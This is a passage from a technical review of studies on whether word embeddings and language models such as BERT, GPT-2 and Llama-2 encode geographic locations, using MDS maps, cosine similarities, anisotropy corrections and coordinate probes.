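This is the Procrustes alignment described earlier, except that a mirror-image map must be flipped first. The a's are the shifts, and the b's set the angle and scale. r² has the same formula as the R² of a coordinate probe, with both coordinates included in each sum. Squaring the scores in the table shows that the aligned map accounts for 28% of the variation in position for the Wall Street Journal, 18% for the Los Angeles Times and 8% for the New York Times.

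This r is never negative, so random maps also score above zero. Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012), in *The Chinese Route Argument*, ran 1,000 simulations for sets of 48 and 50 cities and got an average of 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.07. The New York Times map is about two standard deviations above that average and the Wall Street Journal map nearly six. Affine regression, a more flexible version with six parameters, can also stretch or shear the map. Its chance level is higher, about 0.2 for 50 cities, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

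### What else could produce the map

Louwerse and Zwaan checked whether any of the 300 entries in the city vectors already contained latitude or longitude. The best single entry correlated with latitude at between 0.27 and 0.37, and with longitude at between 0.41 and 0.49, but it was a different entry for each newspaper. These correlations are weak evidence that any entry contained location, because with 50 cities the best of 300 random entries would typically reach about 0.4. This check was the closest the study came to a coordinate probe, but it tested one entry at a time, so it would have missed a direction spread over many entries.

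City names also caused problems. The cosine between "New York" and "New Orleans" was 0.88, but "New York" also had a cosine of 0.54 with "a new book", so the shared word "new" probably accounts for much of the similarity. "Washington" could mean the state or the capital. Louwerse and Zwaan find it remarkable that there is any correlation despite these problems.

State names are a more serious worry. American news stories often open with the city and state, and LSA would place Memphis and Nashville close together because both appear with the word "Tennessee", as in the small example above. Fifteen of the 50 cities are in California or Texas. A model that encoded only each city's state would group those cities correctly and get most of the long distances right, as the country label did in the two-country example.

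To address this, Louwerse and Zwaan replaced LSA with plain counts of how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other. The counts came from a Google collection of word sequences from a trillion words of text. The MDS fit was poor, with a stress of 0.402, but the bidimensional r was 0.32 (p < 0.01), so neither LSA nor the newspaper format is necessary for the effect. However, the corpus was about 250,000 times larger than the newspaper samples, and r was lower than for two of the three newspapers. The counts also don't show whether the map does more than group cities by state, since writers may list cities of the same state together.

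### Newspapers compared with people

In a second study, 28 students from Memphis marked the same cities on paper, inside a square that represented the country. The average marked positions correlated with the true ones at 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude, but the bidimensional r was only 0.56. The four-parameter fit uses one scale factor for both axes, so a map squeezed in one direction fits less well. Drawing a wide country in a square may therefore have lowered the students' score.

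How well the newspaper maps compare with the students' maps depends on the measure. Louwerse and Zwaan found no significant difference between students and newspapers on the bidimensional measure, and Louwerse later described the two as on par. When the axes were scored separately, the students did significantly better than every newspaper.

The newspaper positions also correlated with the students' positions, with six correlations ranging from 0.40 to 0.59. Louwerse and Zwaan suggest that people may have learned some of their geography from text in the same way. However, both sets of positions resemble the true map, so they would correlate even if people had learned no geography from text. Holding true position constant, with the partial correlation formula given earlier, lowers the six correlations to between 0.19 and 0.50. Only the two for the New York Times then exceed 0.28, the level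 needed for significance with 50 cities.

Louwerse and Zwaan also compared errors by region and found that newspapers located nearby cities less accurately than remote ones. The Los Angeles Times had its largest errors in the West, while the two New York papers had larger errors than the Los Angeles Times in the Northeast and Midwest. Earlier research found a similar pattern in people, with Texans misjudging the latitudes of Mexican cities more than Canadians from Alberta did. The newspaper result is fragile, partly because the Northeast had only three cities. The errors are differences between estimated and actual coordinates after rescaling each axis to run from 0 to 100. The average latitude error was 44.5, more than the average difference of 33 between two random numbers in that range. A reversed axis would produce errors of that size.

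A fictional world allows a cleaner comparison with people, since nobody has travelled there. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (Louwerse and Benesh, 2012) found that co-occurrences of cities in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted their positions in Middle-earth. Some participants had read Tolkien's texts and others had memorized a map. The two groups placed the cities very similarly, but the positions computed from the text matched the readers' estimates better than the map group's. This is more direct support than the American data for the idea that readers use such statistics, because it compares people who learned the geography from different sources.

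### China and the Middle East

Louwerse and colleagues repeated the LSA experiment with Chinese books and with a collection of Arabic books and news. The bidimensional r was 0.57 for 48 Chinese cities and 0.53 for 50 Middle Eastern cities. Both are as high as the best American result, and neither corpus was about geography.

They list the MDS position of every city, so readers can check where the maps are accurate. In China, the northeastern cities form a recognizable group, which raises the correlation with latitude. But the map puts Kowloon, part of Hong Kong, closer to Tangshan, more than 1,900 km to the north, than to Hong Kong.

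The Middle Eastern map looks very much like a set of country labels. The article refers to Arabic-speaking countries, but its table includes 19 cities in Iran. On the map's second axis, 18 of these have values above 0.78, while all 31 cities outside Iran have values below zero. That axis correlates with longitude at 0.57, and a variable that is 1 for Iranian cities and 0 for all others correlates with longitude at 0.54. Among the cities outside Iran, Aleppo in Syria and Dammam on the Persian Gulf occupy almost the same point, although they are about 1,640 km apart. Most of what looks like longitude on this map can therefore be explained by whether a city is Iranian, which cannot be seen from the bidimensional r of 0.53.

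### Placing an unknown city among known ones

Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, got considerably higher scores from the same three newspapers by adjusting the document length, corpus size and number of LSA dimensions. The average r ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across different limits on document length, and was highest when very short documents were left out. Using 200 dimensions worked better than the customary 300. However, they chose these settings by their score on the same 50 cities, and they used the affine regression, which has a higher chance level.

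They then fixed 49 cities at their true positions and used the MDS program to place only the remaining one, based on its LSA similarities to the others, repeating this for each city. The best average was 0.68, hardly higher than before, but the average now stayed between 0.63 and 0.68 whatever the limit on document length. The fixed cities also determine the map's orientation, which similarities alone can't do.

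Their last method doesn't use MDS at all. They took 1,283 American places of known location and measured how strongly each was associated with each of the 50 cities in the Google word sequences. The measure was pointwise mutual information,

I(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

which compares how often two names occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If they occur together eight times as often as expected, I is 3. For each city, Recchia and Louwerse took the k places with the highest values, dropped any that were more than 600 miles from the group's central place, and averaged the latitudes and longitudes of the rest. With k between 1 and 20, r ranged from 0.78 to 0.91.

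They point out that the gain doesn't show that this measure is better than LSA, because the method used far more text and far more known places. But it achieved the gain using only each city's strongest associations, which fits Lin and Kriegeskorte's hypothesis that near neighbours carry most of the information in a representation.

### Does the map depend on joint mentions?

Newspapers don't allow an experimenter to change how often two cities appear together while leaving everything else alone. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, therefore wrote artificial corpora. They drew three maps of 20 invented cities, one random, one in clusters and one in a circle, and described every pair in short statements such as "A is near to B" or "A is north of B". Each corpus had 10,000 statements. In half of the corpora, all pairs appeared equally often. In the other half,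 pairs of nearby cities appeared more often than distant pairs. (The printed formula for this has the probability rising with distance, but the text makes the intention clear.)

They trained four standard models on each corpus: LSA, CBOW, GloVe and PPMI. CBOW and GloVe learn word vectors, and PPMI uses pointwise mutual information with negative values set to zero. The fifth model was the Instance Theory of Semantics (ITS). They converted each model's similarities into distances, ran MDS and scored the maps with the affine regression. The table gives the range of r across the three maps and two kinds of statement.

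| Model | All pairs equally often | Nearby pairs more often |
|---|---|---|
| LSA | 0.20–0.41 | 0.09–0.87 |
| CBOW | 0.11–0.77 | 0.67–0.99 |
| GloVe | 0.06–0.77 | 0.88–1.00 |
| PPMI | 0.11–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 |
| ITS | 0.83–1.00 | 0.84–1.00 |

With only 20 cities, random maps score about 0.3 on average in an affine fit, so the standard models were mostly at chance when all pairs appeared equally often. Both scores of 0.77 came from the clustered map with compass statements, and even there GloVe did not separate the two clusters properly.

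In the corpora where the standard models failed, every city was mentioned together with every other, but the number of joint mentions was unrelated to distance. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2021), the journal version under the same title, concludes that standard models need direct co-occurrences that mirror proximity.

Even this result comes from very sparse text. The artificial statements contain no rivers, state names or football teams that neighbouring cities might share, so LSA had no indirect evidence of which cities are close. The compass words also help little, because every "A is north of B" comes with a "B is south of A". The standard models ignore word order, so each pair adds one "north" and one "south" to both cities' contexts. In newspapers, cities that are never mentioned together can still have similar contexts, which is why Louwerse and Zwaan used LSA. Why these patterns yield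 a map is a mathematical question about co-occurrence statistics.

ITS succeeds because it doesn't compress a city into one vector during training. It stores every statement separately and works out similarity only when asked. To compare A and B, it takes a third word C, retrieves the statements that contain both A and C and those that contain both B and C, and compares what else is in them. It repeats this for every other word and adds up the results:

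sim(A, B) = Σ cos(context(A, C), context(B, C))

If A and B are both far from C, both retrievals return "far from" and the similarity goes up, but if A is near C and B is far from it, the retrievals differ. The model uses the content of the statements about each pair, so their frequency hardly matters. The corpora already contained this information, but the standard models lost it by merging all the statements about a city into a single vector.

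### Direction from compass words

Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that their map can't distinguish north from south or east from west. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, describe this as a general limit of the earlier studies, which recovered the relative positions of places from text but not their absolute locations. Their method avoids this limit by including the words for the compass points.

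They used fastText, a static word embedding available in many languages, and took the vectors of 25 European capitals in eight languages. For a city with vector k, they defined

linguistic latitude = cos(k, North) − cos(k, South)

linguistic longitude = cos(k, East) − cos(k, West)

A city whose vector is closer to "North" than to "South" gets a positive latitude. No map or known location enters the calculation.

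True latitude explained 24% of the variance in linguistic latitude, and true longitude explained 10% of the variance in linguistic longitude (p < 0.001 for both). The slope for latitude was 0.002 per degree, so the 22 degrees between Athens and Helsinki correspond to a difference of only about 0.04 in the score.

Linguistic latitude is closely related to a coordinate probe. If all vectors are first scaled to length one, it equals k · (North − South), a weighted sum of the entries of k. A coordinate probe learns such weights from cities with known positions, while here they come from the vectors of two ordinary words, so a positive result is harder to attribute to fitting. Other explanations are still possible. In Europe, "East" and "West" also have political meanings, and a vector for Warsaw or Sofia could lean towards "East" because of the Cold War.

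Gatti and colleagues then tested whether the same scores predict how people behave. They showed 43 Italian students pairs of Italian cities and asked which city was farther north. The true difference in latitude better predicted whether students answered correctly, but the linguistic difference better predicted how quickly they answered. Another 41 students saw a red dot on a blank map of Italy and chose which of two cities it marked. The results followed the same pattern, but the linguistic predictors had a smaller advantage for response times and explained only about 1% of the variance in them. Gatti and colleagues conclude that people combine spatial knowledge with what they have learned from language.

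On a smaller scale, *A Map of Words* (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2023) found that fastText distances between underground stations also rose with geographical distance in Berlin, London, Milan and Paris, but not significantly in Madrid.

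## City similarity in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019, compute a new vector for a city each time its name appears, based on the surrounding sentence, whereas static word embeddings give each city one fixed vector. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) tested whether these models contain more geographic information than Word2Vec, a static embedding from 2013. They measured cosine similarities between cities and trained coordinate probes on the same vectors, so the two kinds of evidence are directly comparable.

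Their list had 3,527 cities, all with at least 100,000 inhabitants, and 249 countries and territories. They put each name into three short sentences: "He lives in X", "She moved to X" and "I come from X". For each sentence they averaged the name's activations over the last four layers and, where the tokenizer had split the name, over its tokens. As described earlier, this averaging has a drawback in GPT-2, because it gives names with the same beginning more similar vectors.

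Liétard and colleagues tested five transformers. They used BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in hidden words, each in a base version (12 layers, 768 numbers per activation) and a large version (24 layers, 1,024 numbers). They tested GPT-2 in only one size. They then computed the cosine similarity of every pair of cities and averaged it separately for pairs within a country and pairs in different countries.

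| Model | Different countries | Same country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| RoBERTa | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

In all six models, cities in the same country are more similar on average than cities in different countries. The transformers' cosine similarities are all so high that there is little room for a gap between the two groups, so Word2Vec appears to separate countries far better than any transformer.

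### Why the cosines are so high

A transformer's vectors tend to point in similar directions, which is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it by averaging the cosine similarity between random words from different sentences. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be zero. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

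A shift shared by all the vectors is enough to cause this. Write each activation as m + x, where m is the average of all activations and x is what distinguishes one word from another. Suppose for simplicity that every x has the same length and is at right angles to m. Then

1 − cos(m + x, m + y) = k (1 − cos(x, y)), with k = |x|² / (|m|² + |x|²)

If m is three times as long as x, k is 0.1. Two pairs of cities with cosines of 0.5 and 0 before the shift have cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 after it. The gap falls from 0.5 to 0.05, although the cities' positions relative to each other are unchanged.

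Recent measurements fit this picture quite well. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 the average vector of a word lies about 0.8|m| from the common centre in the early and middle layers, and 0.3|m| in the last. For unrelated words, the formula gives expected cosines of 0.61 in the early and middle layers and 0.92 in the last, close to what Ethayarajh found. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, a newer Google model, the distance is 0.6 to 0.7|m|, so the problem isn't confined to old models.

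Anisotropy only partly explains the high city cosines. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found average cosines of 0.37 to 0.51 between random words in BERT's last four layers, well below the 0.77 for cities in different countries. City names are words of the same kind, and here they appear in identical sentences, so they should resemble each other more than random words do.

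Timkey and van Schijndel traced most of the anisotropy to a few vector entries, which they call rogue dimensions. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 entries produce 97% of the average cosine. Removing five entries brought the average down to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model they tested. The rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, and they have little influence on GPT-2's predictions. City names come fourth in all three of Liétard and colleagues' sentences, so differences in starting position can't explain their results.

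### What centring and standardising would change

Liétard and colleagues reported the raw cosines. Ethayarajh's correction subtracts the average cosine of random words. It would lower both averages by the same amount, so the gaps between them wouldn't change.

Centring would change them, because it removes m by subtracting the average vector before computing the cosines. If the average is taken over the cities, the cosine between countries falls to about zero. Under the assumptions of the formula, the cosine within countries becomes the old gap divided by one minus the old between-country cosine. For GPT-2 this is 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09, so cities in the same country are 9% closer in cosine distance than cities in different countries. This relative gap is 36% for Word2Vec and 34% for BERT-large, so the large difference between those two models in the raw table mostly disappears.

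These are estimates from averages rounded to two decimals, and they would fail where a few entries vary enormously. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single entry in BERT's next-to-last layer, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones, compared with 99.8% for Word2Vec. Centring leaves such variation in place, though it brought cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity in most models, but not in GPT-2's last layer. Euclidean distance is also affected, because subtracting one vector from another cancels a shared shift but entries with a large variance still dominate the result.

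Standardising also divides each entry by its standard deviation, so no single entry can dominate. It worked best of the corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel compared, and it improved the match with human judgments in nearly all layers. They also found that the last layers, which had seemed poor at representing word meaning, were about as good as the middle ones after correction. This matters for the city results, which come entirely from last layers.

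Whitening goes further and gives every direction the same variance, including directions that combine many entries. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) applied it to cosine-based tests of social bias in seven models. More than 30% of the results gained or lost statistical significance. The measured bias rose in some cases and fell in others, so the sign of the error isn't predictable.

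Whitening could also obscure the cities' geographic layout, because it makes every direction contribute equally to the total squared distance. If location took up two of 768 directions and the whitening were computed from the cities, location would contribute about 0.3% of the total squared distance, however much it had contributed before.

In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) changed the similarity measure and left the vectors as they were. Across nineteen models and seven sets of sentence pairs, cosine was as good as any alternative when the variance was well spread across directions. When the variance was concentrated in a few directions, comparing the rank order of the vectors' entries agreed better with human labels than cosine did, by 0.053 in Spearman's coefficient on average. The models with concentrated variance included RoBERTa and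 the much newer Qwen2.5-7B. The gain for cities would probably differ, but the result is a reason to check how the variance is spread before choosing cosine.

### The coordinate probes

Liétard and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the cities and tested them on the rest. Their linear probe was a Lasso regression, which penalizes large weights, as ridge regression does, but sets many of them to exactly zero. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, trained the probe again and averaged the error over ten such runs. The probe error reduction is

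PER = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than it would with shuffled coordinates. For example, BERT's error of 3,780 km and control error of 6,920 km give a score of 0.454.

| Model | Gap in cosine | Relative gap | Lasso error, cities (km) | PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.27 | 36% | 3,447 | 0.498 |
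| BERT | 0.06 | 26% | 3,780 | 0.454 |
| BERT-large | 0.12 | 34% | 3,077 | 0.555 |
| GPT-2 | 0.01 | 9% | 4,498 | 0.364 |
| RoBERTa | 0.03 | 27% | 4,148 | 0.398 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.01 | 14% | 3,686 | 0.466 |

All the models did clearly better than the control, but the errors are very large. Liétard and colleagues put them at 2,500 to 5,000 km overall and describe the predictions as roughly right about the continent. Countries were harder than cities, with Lasso errors between 4,379 and 5,658 km. (The printed control error for RoBERTa on countries, 6,091 km, doesn't match its PER of 0.378 and is probably a misprint for 8,091.)

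They also trained a small neural network with 100 hidden units as a probe. On cities, its error in kilometres was larger than Lasso's for all five transformers. They noted that the network reduced the error slightly more than Lasso, but this is true only of the PER. Its PER was higher only because it fell even further behind Lasso on the shuffled coordinates, with control errors of about 8,000 km instead of 6,900 km. PER is therefore unsuitable for comparing two kinds of probe.

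Word2Vec was the exception, as its error fell from 3,447 km with Lasso to 2,612 km with the network, the best result in the study. Lasso may have put Word2Vec at a disadvantage, because Liétard and colleagues used the same untuned penalty for every model. A model whose vectors have small entries needs larger weights, which Lasso penalizes more.

### Larger models

Probe error fell with model size in both families, by about 700 km from BERT to BERT-large and by about 460 km from RoBERTa to RoBERTa-large. The similarity gap doubled for BERT, from 0.06 to 0.12, but shrank for RoBERTa, from 0.03 to 0.01. RoBERTa-large's probe therefore located cities better than RoBERTa's, although the cosines alone would suggest that the larger model had learned less about which cities belong together.

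Part of the shrinkage comes from anisotropy. The between-country cosine rose from 0.89 in RoBERTa to 0.93 in RoBERTa-large, so the gap would have shrunk from 0.03 to about 0.02 even if the arrangement of cities had stayed the same. Rounding could explain the rest. Because the cosines are rounded to two decimals, the relative gap could be anywhere from 19% to 35% for RoBERTa and from 0 to 27% for RoBERTa-large, and these ranges overlap. The ranges for BERT don't, so rounding can't explain the increase there.

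Alternatively, RoBERTa-large may encode location more clearly but also encode more of everything else. The vectors also encode population, for instance, which the same probes predicted better than chance for cities in every model. Such differences affect raw cosines, but a coordinate probe can ignore them. The published averages can't show which explanation is right, but centred or standardised cosines for the same cities would help.

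### A test with two levels

The similarity analysis sorts city pairs into only two groups, same country and different countries. Paris and Brussels are therefore grouped with Paris and Tokyo, and Lyon and Marseille with Vladivostok and Kaliningrad, which are at opposite ends of Russia. A model that encoded only each city's country would show the largest possible gap in similarity between the groups, but a model that encoded accurate locations and no country information would also show a positive gap. The analysis therefore provides no evidence about whether similarity varies with distance, either between countries or within them.

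Liétard and colleagues had the data for such a test. Their 3,527 cities form 6.2 million pairs, each with a cosine similarity and two known locations, so the team could have correlated cosine similarity with distance or repeated the comparison for different ranges of distance.

Spelling may also contribute to the gap. City names within a country often have parts in common, such as the "zhou" in Hangzhou and Zhengzhou. If two names share a token, averaging over tokens would make their vectors more similar. Word2Vec doesn't split words into fragments, so it isn't affected in this way. The averages may also depend heavily on a few countries. If every pair counts equally, a country with 300 cities contributes 44,850 pairs and one with ten cities contributes 45.

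In a third test, a small neural network used the vectors of two countries to predict whether the countries share a border. It was right in 81% to 87% of cases, against about 50% when the answers were shuffled. The vectors therefore contain some information about which countries are neighbours, but the test again has only two categories, and the network was trained on pairs labelled with the correct answer.

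### How limited is the geography?

Liétard and colleagues conclude that language models encode limited geographic information, and that the transformers do not do much better than Word2Vec. They suggest that linear probes perform poorly because the vectors aren't arranged like the places on Earth. But a linear probe doesn't test whether the two arrangements match. It can succeed when the raw distances look nothing like those on a map, as the four-city example showed, and it can fail because of too little training data or a poorly chosen penalty.

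Gurnee and Tegmark later argued that the result was probably due to small models, since the largest had 345 million parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 is about 200 times larger, not 500 times as they state. Their criticism of studies that use "a few hundred well known cities" is aimed at earlier work such as Louwerse and Zwaan's, and wouldn't apply to a list of 3,527. Their world dataset has 39,585 places, about eleven times as many, but it also includes lakes, buildings and other landmarks.

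Gurnee and Tegmark's much better results with Llama-2 can't be credited to model size alone. The number of places may also have mattered. Liétard and colleagues trained on about 2,820 cities, fewer than three for each of the 1,024 entries in a large model's activation. Gurnee and Tegmark also used the last token instead of an average over tokens, and they tuned the penalty.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, isolated the effect of size better by using one procedure for many models, including the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families. They used 39,504 of Gurnee and Tegmark's places, the prompt "Where is X in the world?" and ridge regression on the last token of the name. R² on held-out places rose consistently with model size, but size was not the only factor, since BERT-large was as accurate as Pythia-1B, a GPT-type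 model three times as large.

Larger models also have longer vectors, which give a probe more weights to fit. To check for this, Godey and colleagues joined each vector to a copy of itself, and the probe's scores fell slightly. This is a weak control because a copy contains no new patterns for the probe to use. In ridge regression, duplicating every entry has the same effect as halving the penalty. Their evidence supports Gurnee and Tegmark's view that larger models make coordinates easier to read, but it comes entirely from trained probes and does not show whether raw distances between city vectors improve too.

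## Latitude, longitude and a globe read from Llama-2

The best-known evidence that language models encode geography comes from coordinate probes. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the latitude and longitude of places around the world from Llama-2's activations, with an R² of up to 0.91. Chen, Gan and colleagues found an average τ of only about 0.2 for distances, but τ and R² measure different things. Some of Gurnee and Tegmark's tests are also relevant to distances, although they never correlated two tables of distances.

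### Three sets of places

Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset has 39,585 places from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They kept only places whose English Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views over three years, because they assumed a model was unlikely to have learned about the others. A second dataset has 29,997 places in the 48 contiguous United States, including counties, postcodes and colleges. The third has 19,838 schools, churches, bridges, housing projects and other sites in New York City. Some of these sites belong to the same complex, such as an airport, so the researchers put each complex entirely in either the training data or the test data.

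The world dataset leans towards English-speaking countries and has an especially large number of British railway stations. About a quarter of the names ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the last token would not be the name of a state. But "Iowa" still comes before the last token, so the activation there can reflect it. A probe could therefore place the county in the right state even if the model had no information about the county.

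### What the probes recovered

The table gives R² on held-out places for activations taken 60% of the way through each model, where accuracy had stopped rising. The "network" is a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 256 units.

| Model | Probe | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2-7B | Network | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.204 |
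| Llama-2-13B | Linear | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-13B | Network | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | Linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |
| Llama-2-70B | Network | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 |

An R² of 0.911 means that the probe's typical error is about 30% of the error from always predicting the average location, since √(1 − 0.911) ≈ 0.30. For New York, the figure is 80% even with the largest model.

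For the 70B model, the network has more than two million weights but barely improves on the linear probe. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the model encodes location linearly. On the world data, though, the network improves on the linear probe for every model, explaining 13% to 19% of the variance that the probe left unexplained. Some information about location may therefore be nonlinear, at least when the target is latitude and longitude.

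Part of the score comes from the names themselves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, counted the sequences of two to four characters in each name and trained regressions on these counts, without any language model. Spelling alone gave an R² of 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York. This is plausible, since a name ending in "-zhou" is probably in China and one ending in "-ville" probably isn't. Garg then rescales the probe's score so that 0 means no better than spelling and 1 means perfect:

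U = (R² − R²(spelling)) / (1 − R²(spelling))

Llama-2-70B scores 0.77 on the world data, 0.75 on the United States and 0.04 on New York, where the 7B model scores below a spelling baseline. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that sufficiently large models might eventually form detailed maps of single cities, because the largest model had its best relative performance on New York. Garg points out that larger models may just make better use of the borough names and numbers in the place names.

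The world and US results are well above what spelling can explain, but a model could achieve this without an internal map. Barenholtz found that static word vectors for the same names also recover much of the variation in the coordinates.

### How much of the activation is about location?

In the earlier ports example, a probe recovered every position perfectly even though position contributed only 5% of the total squared distance. To see whether location also contributes little in Llama-2, Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the activations to their k largest principal components and trained probes on those k numbers alone. The smallest of these probes have 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights than probes trained on the full activations.

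The Spearman correlation between predicted and true coordinates rose much faster with k than R² did. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that location explains enough variance to appear among the top dozen components, and that the probe needs the additional weights mainly to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees. If so, location should also visibly affect raw distances.

The first several components, however, separate types of place, such as towns, lakes and buildings. The raw distance between a town and the lake beside it would partly reflect the difference in type, so in this dataset it would be better to compare raw distances among cities only. But the directions that encode location seem to be much the same for all types. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one type left out at a time, then tested them on that type. For Llama-2-70B on the world data, this raised their proximity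 error, which adjusts for how crowded an area is, only from 0.113 to 0.147, where chance is 0.5.

The prompt experiments suggest a further problem with raw distances. The ten random tokens that made the regressions clearly worse were different for every place. A retrained probe can correct for a shift that is the same for all places, but it can't correct for one that varies from place to place, which would also distort the raw distances.

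A linear probe can also read geographic quantities other than latitude and longitude. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) searches for any smooth function of location that can be predicted linearly from activations in the middle of Llama-2-7B, using 17,381 places in the mainland United States. It found many such functions, three of which were much more predictable than the rest. After a rotation that makes the functions easier to interpret, many of the top 32 were each concentrated on a single state.

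Features like these could make raw distances match the map poorly even if coordinates are easy to read. If each state had its own direction and nothing else varied, all pairs of places in different states would be equally far apart, so a place in Oregon would be as far from one in Washington as from one in Florida. For neighbouring states to be closer together, they would also have to share broader features.

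A probe also can't show whether the model uses the location it encodes, so Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found several that individually track location well, then switched off two of them in Llama-2-7B to see which predictions on Wikipedia text suffered most. The ten worst cases for one neuron were all about climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna, and in five of the ten worst cases for the other, the correct next word was "Europe". The model seems to use these neurons to work out a place's climate zone or continent, a task that doesn't require exact coordinates. Two neurons are a small sample, and Chen and colleagues used interventions to test whether smaller models use the locations they encode.

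### Countries left out of the training data

Gurnee and Tegmark knew about the problem in the two-country example. If a model has only a separate direction for each country, at right angles to the others, a probe can still place every city at the centre of its country. The geography would then be in the probe, which learned it from the correct answers.

To test this, they left out one country, state or borough at a time, trained the probe on the rest, and measured the proximity error on the places left out. The table compares this error with the error for the same areas after ordinary training, both averaged over all areas.

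| Area | Training | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Ordinary | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.071 |
| Countries | Area left out | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.164 |
| US states | Ordinary | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.121 |
| US states | Area left out | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.188 |
| NYC boroughs | Ordinary | 0.331 | 0.319 | 0.262 |
| NYC boroughs | Area left out | 0.473 | 0.470 | 0.433 |

Errors for countries more than double, but they remain far below the chance level of 0.5. For boroughs they are close to it.

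Model size affects proximity error much less than it affects R². On the world data, proximity error is the same for the 7B and 70B models with ordinary training, and nearly the same with the country left out. For US states, the 70B model's advantage almost disappears when the state is left out. This may be partly because these averages weight each country equally, so Malta counts as much as Brazil, while R² weights each place equally. Still, these figures are little evidence that the larger model arranges left-out areas better.

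Like R², proximity error penalizes a probe that puts a whole country in the wrong place, even if the distances within it are right. The maps of the predictions are more informative because they show that the probe usually put a country left out of the training in the right direction from the centre of the training data, but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the probe reads features the model has learned but memorizes how to convert them into real coordinates.

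The right direction is evidence about distances because of how ridge regression works. Its prediction for a new activation h can be written as

ŷ = ȳ + Σ αᵢ (hᵢ − h̄) · (h − h̄)

where the sum runs over the training places, ȳ and h̄ are their average location and average activation, and each αᵢ is a fitted weight. The new activation enters only through its products with the training activations. As in classical MDS, these products can be computed from distances. Once the training is finished, the predicted location of a left-out country therefore depends only on how far its activations are from those of the training places.

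Take two training countries, one at kilometre −10 with activation (1, 0, 0) and one at kilometre 10 with activation (0, 1, 0). The smallest weights that fit both are −10, 10 and 0. Now test a third country, whose true position is kilometre 12:

- If its activation is (0, 0, 1), its squared distance to each of the others is 2. The probe predicts 0, the average of the training positions.
- If its activation is (0, 0.5, 1), because it shares something with its eastern neighbour, the squared distances are 2.25 to the western country and 1.25 to the eastern one. The probe predicts 5, which is in the right direction but not far enough.

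The second case resembles what Gurnee and Tegmark saw in Llama-2. If the model represented each country only by a label at right angles to all the others, the predictions for held-out countries would all fall at the centre, as in the first case. The activations of neighbouring countries must therefore have something in common.

The experiment doesn't show what that is. It could be position, a language, a climate or membership of a region. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of regional features that cross borders would produce the same result. They suggest that the model represents each place as a mixture of nearby reference points, at scales from continents down to neighbourhoods, and that larger models add more points and finer scales. Two places that shared many reference points would then have similar activations, so short distances would be informative, while most long distances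 would look alike. Modell's state-sized features fit this idea but don't prove it. Barenholtz repeated the test with whole continents left out, which is harder because fewer neighbours remain.

### From an atlas to a globe

The jump in longitude at the date line is a problem for a linear probe. Suva in Fiji and Apia in Samoa are about 1,150 km apart, but their longitudes differ by 350 as plain numbers. If a model gives neighbouring islands similar activations, it is harder for the probe to predict such different longitudes from them. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) notes that longitude, unlike latitude, forms a loop.

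Three-dimensional coordinates avoid the jump. With the Earth's centre as the origin,

x = R cos φ cos λ, y = R cos φ sin λ, z = R sin φ

where φ is latitude and λ longitude. In these coordinates, Suva and Apia are as close as they are on the Earth. A post on the forum LessWrong by jacob_drori (2024), *There is a globe in your LLM*, used x, y and z as the targets for linear probes on Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a successor to Llama-2, with activations taken 70% of the way through. On held-out places, the average distance between the true and predicted points was 535 miles, or about 860 km, in a straight line through the Earth. The post compares this to the distance from Paris to Berlin.

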